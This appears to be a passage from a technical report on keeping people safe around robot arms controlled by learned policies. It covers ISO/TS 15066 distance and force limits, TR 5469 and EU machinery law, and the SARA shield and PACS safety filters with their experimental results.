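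Engineers also cannot easily verify a network against a specification. According to TR 5469, developers of machine-learning functions rely less on specifications and more on data, and a neural network's parameters are often too complex to understand, analyse and verify. Testing cannot replace this verification because it would take too long, as Bloomfield and Rushby argued. The level d limit is far looser than the aircraft rate they considered, but showing with 95 percent confidence that a network meets it would still take about 342 years of error-free operation on one arm, assuming a constant error rate.

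What a deep network has learned is a bigger concern than hardware faults. TR 5469 cites research in which deep networks were fairly insensitive to random bit errors.

### Speed and separation monitoring

SSM requires the robot to have stopped before a person can touch it. The formula in ISO/TS 15066 gives the smallest permissible distance S between them:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C + Z_d + Z_r

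The table lists the terms for an arm moving at 1 metre per second towards an approaching person.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | Distance the person covers while the system reacts (T_r = 0.1 s) and the arm stops (T_s = 0.3 s), at v_h = 1.6 m/s | 0.64 m |
| v_r T_r | Distance the arm covers during the reaction time, at v_r = 1 m/s | 0.10 m |
| B | Braking distance of the arm | 0.15 m |
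| C + Z_d + Z_r | Allowances for how far a person can reach past the sensor before it detects them, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | 0.20 m |
| S | Smallest permissible distance | 1.09 m |

The person's movement accounts for well over half of the required separation distance. Unless the system measures the person's actual speed, ISO/TS 15066 assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, directly towards the robot. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would need a distance of 1.65 metres, so the guarantee holds only if nobody runs.

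A slower reaction also increases the required distance. Person and arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second before braking starts, so each additional tenth of a second adds 26 centimetres. This is a strong reason to keep the generative model out of the stopping function. The VLA described earlier could take about two thirds of a second to act on a new picture. If the stop had to wait for it, the required distance would grow to about 2.6 metres, which is beyond the reach of most collaborative arms.

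Slowing down lets the person come closer. If the arm always brakes at the rate implied by the example, 3.3 metres per second squared, the formula becomes

S = 0.36 + 0.58v + 0.15v²

where v is the arm's speed in metres per second and S is in metres. At 0.25 metres per second the arm needs 51 centimetres. A filter can also apply the formula in reverse, and compute the highest speed allowed at the measured distance. With the person 70 centimetres away, the limit is 0.52 metres per second. This is a certified set in the sense of Wan and colleagues, because the limit is the same whichever model proposes the motion.

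At 36 centimetres the permitted speed falls to zero. When an arm and a worker both reach for a bracket, they will often be closer than that, so under SSM the arm would spend much of its time stopped.

### Power and force limiting

Power and force limiting (PFL) permits contact as long as it stays within the force and pressure limits that ISO/TS 15066 sets for each body region. The limits depend on whether the body part is free to move away.

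In free contact, which the specification calls transient, the arm hits a hand that can recoil. The force lasts a fraction of a second and depends mainly on the arm's speed and moving mass. In clamped, or quasi-static, contact, the arm traps the hand against the bench, and the motors may keep pushing. An ordinary position controller increases the torque when the gripper is blocked, so a safety function has to limit the force and stop the push. For the hand, the specification permits 140 newtons in clamped contact, roughly the weight of a 14-kilogram object, and 280 newtons in free contact. It permits no free contact with the skull or face.

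For free contact, integrators can convert a force limit F into a speed limit. The specification treats the body part as a mass m_h on a spring of stiffness k, struck by a robot of effective mass m_r, which gives

v = F / √(μk), where μ = m_h m_r / (m_h + m_r)

If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kilograms hits a hand, the force limit of 280 newtons allows a speed of 1.36 metres per second, because the hand is light and easily pushed away. This calculation uses the specification's values for the hand, an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms and a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre. The chest has the same force limit but an effective mass of 40 kilograms and a stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre, and the permitted speed falls to 0.63 metres per second. If the robot is carrying a 10-kilogram part, the limit for the chest drops to 0.48 metres per second. The lower of the force-based and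 pressure-based limits applies. Pressure depends on the shape of the contacting object, so a force that is tolerable through a rounded pad may pierce the skin through the tip of a screwdriver.

Integrators have to know which parts of the body the arm could hit, where it could trap them, and what it will be carrying. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that Part 1 now divides robots into Class I and Class II for functional safety requirements and includes a test for the maximum force a Class I robot can exert.

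The reduced-speed function in Part 2 is simpler. It caps the speed at a value chosen for the application, which is at most 250 millimetres per second according to IBF Solutions. The rule comes from manual operation, for example when someone stands beside the arm to teach it a movement and needs time to react. The cap is easy to verify, but it does not by itself make contact safe because it does not account for mass or clamping. The SARA shield, a later design, limits contact energy instead.

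### Where the standards allow AI

According to TR 5469, established functional safety standards mostly do not address AI, and some explicitly forbid it in safety functions. The report describes problems and methods but sets no binding requirements. It covers both AI inside safety functions and conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment.

TR 5469 sorts AI by where it is used and by how well engineers can assess it, to show which methods apply. The usage levels run from A1, where AI makes automated decisions inside a safety function, to D, where it is outside the safety function and cannot affect it. At level C, the AI is also outside the safety function but can influence it indirectly, for example by changing how often the safety system has to act. Engineers can assess class I technology with existing standards, while class II needs additional methods, and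 class III had no known adequate methods in 2024.

A VLA would probably fall into class III, so its treatment under TR 5469 would depend almost entirely on its usage level. For class III at levels A1 to C, TR 5469 offers no known way to reduce the risk sufficiently. At level D, existing functional safety methods apply to all three classes, and the AI may even continue to learn during operation. A VLA behind a filter is outside the safety function, but a clumsy one makes the filter act more often, which is TR 5469's own example of level C. To argue for level D, a manufacturer would have to show that the filter remains effective however often the VLA triggers it, and that the VLA cannot interfere with the filter through a software fault or a shared computer. Wan and colleagues' theorem supports the first claim, given its no-bypass rule and a sound gate, but the second has to be established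 through engineering.

TR 5469 also describes the filter as a "safety cage" in which a non-AI function restricts the AI controller to an acceptable range of outputs. It warns that crude limits can inhibit the AI so much that the system merely behaves like the limiter. It also warns that a fixed range of outputs is usually unsuitable for machines with inertia. For these machines, it suggests barrier functions, but notes that their safe regions tend to be conservative.

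A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this description into requirements. The scope of Part 1, as listed by the German standards body DIN in *Artificial intelligence*, again includes non-AI functions that protect a system using AI. The work was still under way in 2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, was a committee draft whose comment period closed in April.

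### European law

Standards are usually voluntary, but machines sold in Europe must also meet legal requirements. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, so the directive still governs new machines in December 2026. IBF Solutions documents a correction to the start date, which older guides give as 14 January.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* sets out six categories for which the Regulation requires assessment by an outside body. These include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. Ordinary presence detectors and safety logic units are on a separate list, which lets manufacturers assess them internally if they follow suitable harmonised standards. This gives manufacturers a practical reason, besides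 the technical ones, to keep machine learning out of the safety layer.

The scope of "self-evolving" is less clear. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues that the term includes networks whose parameters are fixed before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training and appears in operation. On that reading, most learned person detectors used for safety would need outside assessment, whereas the everyday sense of the term would limit the requirement to detectors that keep learning after sale.

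The rules for control systems resemble the two-layer design. Manufacturers must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A filter that recalibrated its own margins during operation would have to satisfy this rule. Kushwaha and Biron recalibrated margins between policies, but only in simulation. If a machine's behaviour is self-evolving, the control system must also keep it within its "defined task and movement space" and record data on its software's safety-related decisions. Manufacturers must keep these data for a year.

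Machines with AI in a safety role were also due to come under the technical requirements of the EU's AI Act by August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved machinery to the part of the Act under which only a few of its articles apply directly. The change was long contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* from KAN, Germany's occupational safety and standardisation body. The European Commission must now write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) says that the effect will depend on the content of those rules, and that the Machinery Regulation does not yet have harmonised standards for AI. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards made for the AI Act, and the general safety requirements for machinery still apply.

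The same amendment changed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or convenience, unless its failure would endanger people. A VLA that moves brackets is used for automation, so its status depends on whether its failure would endanger anyone. If an independent filter reliably stops every dangerous motion, the manufacturer can argue that it would not. That argument is much harder to make if the arm's safety relies in any way on the VLA working correctly. The amendment does not mention filters, so regulators or courts may take a different view.

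### What a certificate leaves out

A certified protective stop will act with a stated reliability when a specified event occurs. Assessors can establish this without knowing whether the policy picks up the right bracket. An arm driven by OpenVLA, which failed more than half of its simulated runs in Godwin's test, could still have a protective stop that fully meets performance level d.

The assessment also covers a particular application, and a policy that accepts spoken instructions can take the robot outside that application without breaking any limit the filter checks. Suppose the integrator calculated the PFL speeds for rounded plastic parts, and a worker asks the arm to pass a screwdriver. A VLA may well comply. The arm would stay below its certified speed and force, but the contact pressure could exceed its limit because the calculation assumed a blunt object. The filter could enforce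 the movement space with position limits, but a "defined task" has no such simple boundary. Keeping the arm to its assessed tasks would require a restricted list of instructions, a gripper that cannot hold sharp tools, or a separate check on what the arm has picked up.

Certification to ISO 10218 is also limited to industrial settings. ISO's summary of Part 2 excludes places open to the public, so the certificate would not apply to an arm in a shop or a home. Legged robots, which may fall over when they stop, need their own standards.

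## SARA shield: limiting contact energy whatever the robot is told to do

Power and force limiting lets an arm keep moving close to a person, but the permitted speed depends on which part of the body the arm could hit and whether that part can recoil. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) present SARA shield (Safe Autonomous human-robot collaboration through Reachability Analysis), a safety filter that recalculates that speed every few milliseconds. It leaves the arm at full speed when no contact is possible, and otherwise slows it only as much as the possible contact requires.

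SARA shield's predecessors were stricter about contact. The method in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) stopped the arm completely before anyone could touch it, so it could not hand anyone a tool. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) added a mode that allowed contact, but only after slowing the arm to 5 millimetres per second.

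### One control cycle

The policy gives the shield a goal, such as a set of joint angles that puts the gripper above the bracket. In Thumm and Althoff's example, the policy sets a new goal 5 times a second, and the shield checks the motion 250 times a second.

In each cycle, the shield plans an intended trajectory towards the goal and takes only the next time step from it. It then adds a failsafe trajectory to the end of this step. This trajectory brakes the arm to a standstill along the path it was already following. Thumm and colleagues call the step and the braking motion together the monitored trajectory.

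The shield then computes reachable sets for the whole monitored trajectory. The arm's set is a thin sleeve around the planned path, because the only uncertainty is a small tracking error. The person's set is much larger. It starts from the measured pose, adds the measurement error and delay, and grows at 1.6 metres per second in every direction. If the arm needs 0.3 seconds to stop, the person's hand could move up to 48 centimetres in that time. In general, such sets can't be computed exactly, so the shield encloses them in capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Checking whether two capsules overlap takes very little computation.

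Finally, the shield goes through the trajectory in short intervals and compares every link of the arm with every body part. Each pair passes if it meets one of these conditions:

- their reachable sets do not overlap, so they cannot touch;
- they could touch, but the body part would be free to recoil, and the link's energy is below the limit for free contact;
- the arm could clamp the body part, and the link's energy is below the lower limit for clamped contact.

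If any pair fails in any interval, the shield rejects the whole monitored trajectory and the arm follows the last one that passed, which means it brakes. Otherwise, the arm executes the intended step. The check took 0.41 milliseconds on average on a single processor core, about a tenth of a 4-millisecond cycle.

### Why the arm stays safe

The shield checks the arm's motion only up to the next standstill, but its guarantee has no time limit. The proof shows by induction that the arm starts with a verified way to stop and still has one after every cycle.

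The arm starts at rest, where it has no kinetic energy and needs no braking. Suppose it starts a cycle with a verified braking motion available from its current state. The shield tests a new monitored trajectory. If the test succeeds, the arm executes the intended step and reaches the start of the new braking motion, which the same test verified. If the test fails, the arm follows the braking motion it already had. Either way, the next cycle also starts with a verified way to stop, and so does every cycle after that.

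The older braking motion remains valid even if the person has moved since the shield verified it. The reachable set already contained every position the person could reach, within the assumed speed limit, before the arm came to rest. If a new trajectory passes the check while the arm is braking, the arm resumes work without having to stop first.

The argument holds for any policy, so the same shield could later be used with diffusion policies, although Thumm and Althoff had developed it for reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns by trial and error. In the terms of Wan and colleagues, the shield is a gate that admits only motions that are safe for every pose consistent with the measurements, so retrying does not help get an unsafe motion through. The braking motion has the same role as the verified controller in Simplex, except that the shield computes and verifies a new braking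 motion in every cycle.

### Clamped or free

Thumm and colleagues cite experiments in which sharp objects had to move 5 to 20 times faster to cause serious skin injuries when the body part could recoil than when it was clamped. A shield that treated every contact as clamped would therefore slow the arm far more than necessary.

The arm can clamp a hand only against something rigid, such as the bench, a wall or another link of the arm. At a bench, the hand's reachable set nearly always touches such a surface, so checking for that alone would class almost every contact as clamped. The shield therefore rules out clamping when the gap is wider than the hand, when the link is moving away from the surface, or when the arm's design prevents two links from closing on anything.

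To test for movement, the shield calculates a lower bound on how fast any point of the link is moving away from the surface, and rules out clamping only if that bound is not negative. Checking only the closest point would not be enough, because as a link swings about its joint, the end nearest the bench may be rising while the far end comes down on somebody's fingers.

Two hands, one on top of the other, can get trapped in a gap that is too wide to trap one hand. The shield therefore merges body parts that might be touching into one, adds up their thicknesses, and applies the lowest of their energy limits. The thicknesses are 95th-percentile values from a German standard on body measurements. Somebody has to tell the system when an unusually large person works beside the arm.

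### From energy to speed

An arm with effective mass m and speed v carries a kinetic energy of ½mv². An energy limit T therefore allows a speed of

v = √(2T / m)

The effective mass is the mass a person would feel in a collision, and it changes with the arm's posture. In one of Thumm and colleagues' tests, with a Schunk LWA 4P arm, it was 4.261 kilograms. The table converts some of their limits into speeds for that mass.

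| Contact | Energy limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt tool on the chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |
| Blunt tool on the hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Edge on a free hand | 0.375 J | 0.42 m/s |
| Blunt tool on the face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
| Edge on a clamped hand | 0.02 J | 0.10 m/s |

Slowing down takes less room than stopping. Take an arm that moves at 1 metre per second and brakes at 3.3 metres per second squared, while a hand approaches it at 1.6. To stop before they meet, it must begin braking when they are 63 centimetres apart. To slow to 0.48 metres per second it can wait until they are 37 centimetres apart. (Both figures leave out sensing delays.)

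For blunt contact with a free hand, the shield is stricter than the formula in ISO/TS 15066. With the specification's values for the hand and an effective mass of 4.261 kilograms, the formula would allow about 1.4 metres per second, nearly three times the shield's limit of 0.48. The formula gives a higher speed because it accounts for the hand's recoil, whereas the shield counts all of the arm's energy.

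The table also shows that a single speed limit can be too strict for some contacts and too loose for others. At 0.25 metres per second, the standard's cap for reduced speed, this arm carries 0.13 joules. That is about a quarter of the limit for blunt contact with the hand, so the arm is slower than it needs to be. But it is more than six times the limit for a hand clamped under an edge, and slightly above the limit for blunt contact with the face. At the same speed, an arm with an effective mass above about 16 kilograms would also exceed the limit for blunt contact with the hand. Thumm and colleagues conclude that the cap cannot guarantee safe contact for all collaborative robots.

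### Where the limits come from

The limits for blunt contact come from a draft of the revised ISO 10218-2 and are meant to prevent pain. Standards bodies have assumed that a limit on pain also prevents injury. Behrens, Pliske and Piatek tested this assumption on 22 volunteers, increasing the strength of blunt impacts to the hand and arm over several weeks until bruising or swelling appeared. The pain limits gave suitable protection against injury, but not at every location tested.

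The limits for sharp objects rest on experiments with pigs' feet. In 720 tests, Kirschner, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unconstrained Collision Injury Protection Data Sets*, swung a weighted pendulum with a metal tip at feet mounted on a second pendulum, which could swing back as a free arm would. At up to 0.5 metres per second, no tip cut the skin when the second pendulum had the effective mass of a hand and forearm, but when it had the mass of a whole arm, a small tetrahedral tip they call an edge caused cuts in 17 percent of tests. Thumm and colleagues set a lower limit for this tip against the upper arm and chest, 0.2 joules instead of 0.375.

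All of those impacts were perpendicular to the skin, while a hand in a workshop is more likely to receive a glancing blow. Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, added 1,080 tests at an angle. Free glancing contacts caused fewer injuries than perpendicular ones, so the older limits are conservative for such contacts. It is less clear how well pigs' feet represent human hands. Pig skin is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, compared with about 2.3 millimetres on the back of a human hand.

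Because its limits come from two sources, the shield oddly permits 2.0 joules when a wedge hits a free hand, four times the limit for a blunt tool. The wedge limit is probably higher because tests on dead tissue can detect cuts but not pain. An arm that stays within this limit should not cut the worker, but the blow may well hurt.

### What the experiments found

To measure how much less work an arm does under the shield, Thumm and colleagues made 30 three-minute recordings of six people, each doing five tasks beside a stationary arm. The tasks were placing blocks, building a tower, solving a puzzle, driving screws and assembling parts of a robot. They then simulated an arm doing pick-and-place work among the recorded people under several safety methods. Efficiency is the share of its trajectory that the arm completed, compared with an arm that had no safety layer. The figures below are for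 a blunt tool.

| Safety method | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Stop whenever anyone is within 1.17 m of the arm's base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop as late as reachable sets allow (dynamic SSM) | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s when anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as clamped | 82.3% |
| Limit speed by effective mass, assuming that people stand still | 83.4% |
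| SARA shield | 92.6% |

Dynamic SSM is the shield's predecessor, so the increase from 59.2 to 82.3 percent shows the value of permitting contact at limited energy. Distinguishing clamped from free contact adds another ten percentage points. The gain was about the same for sharp tools, where it makes sense. It is puzzling for a blunt tool, because the published limits are identical for clamped and free contact, so the distinction should make no difference.

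The recorded people had no moving arm to react to, which might have made the simulation unrealistic. Thumm and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on the real Schunk arm, with a user working beside it while it moved. SARA shield reached 93.7 percent and dynamic SSM 55.9 percent, both close to the simulated results. Dynamic SSM often stopped the arm until the user left the area, whereas SARA shield mostly kept it moving at a lower speed.

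Two further experiments checked the contact itself. In one, the arm pressed against a device that measures collision forces and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. The researchers tested four tool shapes on five body parts, five times each, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They had entered the position of the simulated body part by hand, so the experiment tested the energy control but not the sensing. It also tested mainly the first impact. The shield needs a separate function to stop the arm from pressing on a trapped hand, and the experiment used a simple one that relied on a force sensor and reacted within 100 milliseconds.

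In the other experiment, the arm struck a freely swinging pendulum, and the height of the swing showed how much energy the pendulum had received. It never received more than the shield's limit, for limits from 0.1 to 0.7 joules and pendulums from 1.1 to 6.1 kilograms. Thumm and colleagues infer that the arm's own energy stayed within the limit, but this follows only if the arm passed on all its energy. They acknowledge that at higher speeds the pendulum received much less than the limit, possibly because the collision was not elastic. The result is better evidence about the energy that reaches a person than about the energy of the arm.

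*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) also applied the limits to a factory robot's recorded motions. The peak energy in the zone where the robot slows down for people was 0.295 joules, well below the 0.49 allowed for a blunt contact with the hand but nearly three times the limit for the face. The analysis leaves out the head because the robot works below 1.2 metres, under average head height, so the conclusion would not hold for a worker who bends down to pick something up.

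### When the assumptions fail

The proof holds only under certain conditions. In TUMcps' *SARA shield*, the code that Thumm's group has published, many of these conditions are entries in a configuration file, including the top speed of each body part, the error and delay of the sensors, the surfaces that could clamp someone, and the shape of the tool. The shield cannot independently detect an incorrect entry.

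#### Faster hands

The assumed top speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, which sets how far safeguards must be from a machine. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* explains that the 2024 edition uses that figure for walking and 2.0 metres per second for arms and hands. Designers may use the lower figure for hands only at distances of at least 50 centimetres, but SARA shield is meant for closer work. Thumm and Althoff used 2.0 metres per second in 2022. Returning to that value would add 12 centimetres to the hand's reachable set over a 0.3-second stop and reduce efficiency somewhat.

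Even the higher figure has exceptions. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024) notes that the standard does not consider running, jumping or falling. If a worker trips and throws out a hand faster than assumed, the hand can leave its reachable set and hit a robot arm that has not yet slowed down. At 1 metre per second, the robot arm in the example carries 2.1 joules, more than four times the limit for blunt contact with the hand.

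#### People who move into the arm

Thumm and colleagues also assume that people do not actively move into a painful contact. The shield allows for a hand approaching at 1.6 metres per second when checking whether contact is possible, but its energy limit counts only the arm's motion. With the specification's effective mass of 0.6 kilograms for the hand, a head-on collision at that speed with an arm moving at its permitted 0.48 metres per second would put about 1.1 joules into the tissue, over twice the limit. Thumm and colleagues criticise the effective-mass method in the table for assuming that people stand still, but their own check makes a similar assumption at the moment of impact.

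No controller could remove this assumption entirely. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second carries 0.77 joules of kinetic energy, so hitting even a stationary robot arm can exceed the limit. But a robot can make such movements more likely. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) measured how often a robot startled or surprised 29 participants into rapid involuntary movements at different speeds and distances. A speed limit based on the results prevented these movements in five out of six validation cases. SARA shield has no such limit, and its main advantage is letting the arm move fast near people.

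#### Where the person is

In the experiments, a motion-capture system tracked the person. Such systems are accurate, but they usually require people to wear markers, which is impractical on a factory floor. If the measured position is off by more than the configured error margin, the shield computes the reachable set in the wrong place and may allow a motion towards the person's actual hand.

Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, replaced motion capture with cameras and a neural network that estimates the person's pose. They used only the mode that stops the arm before contact. With a margin for the network's errors and a top speed of 2.0 metres per second, they bounded the rate of dangerous failures at 1.6 per ten million hours. Adding a learned prediction of the person's motion made the reachable sets much smaller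 but raised the bound to 9.5 per ten million hours, just inside the limit for performance level d.

These figures estimate what Wan and colleagues call Γ, the risk that the person is outside the region where the gate expects them. They apply to a test in which a person was in the arm's path for 2.3 minutes per hour, so a worker who shares the bench all day would face a higher risk. They also exclude recordings in which anyone moved faster than 2.0 metres per second. The failure rate is only part of what level d requires, and Thumm, Frei and colleagues note that their system has a single channel, with no backup if its hardware fails.

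#### What the arm changes

The shield needs a fixed list of every surface that could clamp someone. If a worker puts a heavy toolbox on the bench and nobody adds it to the list, the shield may treat a hand between the toolbox and the gripper as unclamped. If the gripper has an edge, the shield would then allow a contact energy of 0.375 joules, although the limit for a clamped hand is 0.02 joules.

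The policy's actions can change the conditions that the shield's entries describe, which makes the safety argument depend on the policy again. An arm that stacks crates on the bench creates new clamping surfaces. Picking up a screwdriver would invalidate the entry for the tool's shape, just as it would invalidate an integrator's PFL calculation for rounded parts. A 2-kilogram part would add to the moving mass and, at 0.48 metres per second, raise the energy in the example from 0.49 to 0.72 joules. For a fixed task, an integrator can enter the worst case for each of these in advance. For a VLA that accepts any spoken request, the worst case is a sharp, heavy object and a cluttered bench, and allowing for it would make the arm very slow. The alternative is to update the entries while the arm works, but if a learned vision model identifies the objects, the energy limits are only as reliable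 as that model.

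## PACS: braking a diffusion policy along its own path

SARA shield plans towards one goal at a time. Generative policies instead output chunks of many small actions, which they learned from demonstrations in which no filter intervened. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, November 2025) adapts the shield to such policies through path-consistent safety filtering (PACS). PACS can slow or stop the arm, but it never moves the arm off the policy's path.

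### How a safe detour can ruin the task

A diffusion policy learns by imitation. People guide the arm through a task many times, and training fits the policy to their actions in the states they encountered. This training does not teach the policy what to do in other states.

Suppose that in every demonstration the gripper came down on the bracket through a corridor a few centimetres wide. A hand now enters the corridor, and a filter based on a control barrier function moves the gripper 10 centimetres to the side. This prevents an injury, but the wrist camera now shows the bracket from an angle that no demonstration contains. The policy's next actions may therefore be wrong and may take the arm even further from the demonstrations. By the time the hand has gone, the gripper may be closing in the wrong place and miss the bracket.

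Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, describe the problem with two distributions. One, p₀, covers the states in the demonstrations. The other, p_S, covers the states that the arm visits when the filter is on. Training reduces the policy's errors over p₀, but the task depends on its errors over p_S. If e(s) is the probability of a bad action in state s, a standard inequality gives

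average of e over p_S ≤ average of e over p₀ + δ

where δ is the total variation distance between the two distributions, the same measure that Wan and colleagues use for sensors. A policy that errs in 2 percent of familiar states could err in up to 32 percent of the states it meets under a filter with a δ of 0.3. This is a worst case, since a policy may cope well with some new states. Huang and colleagues try to reduce δ by training on more varied demonstrations, whereas PACS tries to keep it small by intervening differently.

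Their experiments show that a detour can sharply reduce task success, though the effect depends on the model. They trained two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on ordinary demonstrations and put an obstacle on the direct path of a Franka arm, with 20 trials per setting. Without a filter, the arm collided every time. A filter that steered around the obstacle prevented every collision, but π0.5's success rate fell from 45 to 5 percent at closing a drawer and from 30 to 5 percent at putting a sponge into a basket. GR00T N1.5's success rate fell from 70 to 40 percent with the drawer but rose from 35 to 40 percent with the sponge.

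### From action chunk to motor command

PACS combines a slow loop with a fast one. In the slow loop, the policy turns camera images and joint angles into a chunk of small changes to the joint angles. In the hardware tests, the diffusion policy output 16 changes at a time, and PACS used the first six, each intended to last 33 milliseconds. PACS adds the changes one after another to the arm's current joint angles to get a series of waypoints.

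It then computes the fastest motion that passes through the waypoints in order and stays within the arm's limits on joint angle, speed, acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes). The computation takes about 5 milliseconds.

The fast loop applies SARA shield's reachability check to this motion at up to 1,000 cycles per second and brakes the arm along the planned path whenever the check fails. The check took 0.20 milliseconds on average, a fifth of a cycle at that rate. After about 200 milliseconds, the policy supplies a new chunk that starts from the arm's current position.

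Braking of this kind changes the timing of a motion but not its shape. Let p(s) be the joint angles at progress s along the path. The arm's joint angles at time t are then

q(t) = p(s(t))

and its joint velocities are p′(s) · ds/dt. Halving ds/dt halves the velocity of every joint, and setting it to zero stops them all, but the arm passes through the same joint angles in every case. Until the next chunk arrives, a filtered arm therefore takes up only positions that the policy had itself proposed.

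The arm's speed can still be unfamiliar to the policy. If the policy received joint velocities as an input, stopping the arm halfway to the bracket would produce a combination of position and speed that no demonstration contains, which is the kind of out-of-distribution state that PACS is meant to prevent. Römer and colleagues therefore give the policy images and joint angles but no velocities, which many recent policies also omit. Their simulated policies received the positions of the gripper and objects at the last two time steps, from which a network could work out the speed, but they still performed well under braking.

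PACS controls how the arm brakes, but the worker's hand is still visible to the cameras, and images with a hand in them may be unlike the training images.

Planning through a whole chunk also solves a problem with older filters that keep to the path, which accept a single goal and plan to stop there. When given a chunk, they either stop the arm at each waypoint, which is slow, or skip waypoints, which loses the fine detail of the motion.

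### The simulated tasks

Römer and colleagues first tested PACS in simulation on three standard tasks: lifting a cube, moving a can, and fitting a square nut over a peg. The obstacle was a ball that moved across the tabletop in fixed patterns. Each policy had learned from 200 demonstrations. The table gives success rates over 100 runs per task.

| Control method | Cube | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
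| Original controller, no filter | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| PACS with the shield off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| PACS, allowing contact at limited energy | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| PACS, stopping before contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| One action at a time, allowing contact | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One action at a time, stopping before contact | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
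| Barrier function | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

PACS plans and follows the motion in the same way with its shield on or off, so comparing the two shows the effect of braking. Success was 0.72 and 0.69 in the two filtered modes and 0.70 with the shield off, so braking had no measurable effect on success.

Römer and colleagues think the drop from 0.91 to 0.70 most likely comes from small inaccuracies in another part of the system, the conversion of gripper positions into joint angles. The simulated policies output gripper positions, which the original controller follows directly but PACS must first convert. Consistent with this explanation, the drop was 40 percentage points for the nut, which leaves the least room for error, and only 8 for the cube. But the conversion may not explain the whole drop, because the two set-ups also differed in timing. The original controller executed eight 50-millisecond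 actions from each chunk, while PACS executed two 100-millisecond actions. Policies that output joint angles from the start, as those in the hardware tests did, do not need the conversion.

Planning through the whole chunk raised average success by 28 points in both modes compared with treating each action as a separate goal. Nearly all of the gain came from the can and nut tasks.

The barrier-function filter also used the conversion to joint angles, so its success rate of 0.04 should be compared with 0.70 as well. Römer and colleagues describe PACS as up to 68 percent better, which is the difference between 0.72 and 0.04 in percentage points. PACS succeeded about 18 times as often.

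### Sorting, handover and feeding

The hardware tests used a Franka Research 3 arm, two cameras and policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. In the sorting task, the arm put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and contact was forbidden. In the handover task, the arm took a block from a person's hand. In the feeding task, it put a fork with food into a mouth and pulled the fork out.

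Handover and feeding both require contact, so PACS limited the arm's energy instead of preventing contact. The limits were 0.265 joules for a free hand, 0.014 for a clamped hand, and 0.001 for the head, where the limit was meant to protect the eye. These limits would correspond to speeds of about 35, 8 and 2 centimetres per second with the effective mass of 4.261 kilograms from the SARA shield example.

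A diffusion policy ran on all three tasks. SmolVLA, a small VLA, ran only on the handover because it performed poorly on the other two. The success rates below come from 30 trials per setting.

| Task | Policy | Success, no filter | Success, PACS | Time in violation, no filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Diffusion policy | 0.77 | 0.80 | 67% |
| Handover | Diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.97 | 32% |
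| Handover | SmolVLA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 41% |
| Feeding | Diffusion policy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 85% |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.80 | 56% |

With PACS, the arm spent no time in violation in any setting. Every trial without it contained a violation, so none counted as a safe success. The paper defines a collision as an overlap between the reachable sets of the arm and the person, so the arm was in violation whenever it could have made contact with more energy than the task allowed, even if it did not touch anyone.

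For the sorting task, Römer and colleagues also tested a barrier-function filter, which succeeded in 13 of 30 trials (43 percent), compared with 24 of 30 for PACS. Their "37 percent" improvement is again a difference in percentage points. Plots of the gripper's path in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* support the explanation that the filter pushed the policy into unfamiliar states. PACS kept the gripper within the region that the demonstrations covered, while the barrier function often pushed it outside. When the policy did recover, it usually needed a few seconds.

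PACS can even make an arm faster when nobody is near. In a separate test without a person, it shortened the sorting task from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds on average, with 93 percent success in both cases. The speedup comes from the trajectory planner, which replaces the fixed timing of the policy's actions with the fastest motion the joint limits permit. A manufacturer could get the same speedup by using the planner without the filter.

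The feeding results need more caution than the others. The 30 measured trials used a printed face with a hole for the mouth, and such a face does not turn, cough or lean forward as a person might. A real person took part only in a demonstration, in which the arm slowed down and handled the fork carefully.

### What 30 trials without a violation can show

If each trial had a probability p of containing a violation, the probability of seeing none in 30 trials would be (1 − p)³⁰. This falls below 5 percent only when p exceeds 0.095, so 30 clean trials are compatible with a violation in nearly one trial out of ten. Pooling all 120 filtered trials lowers this limit on p to 0.025, assuming the four settings are equally risky.

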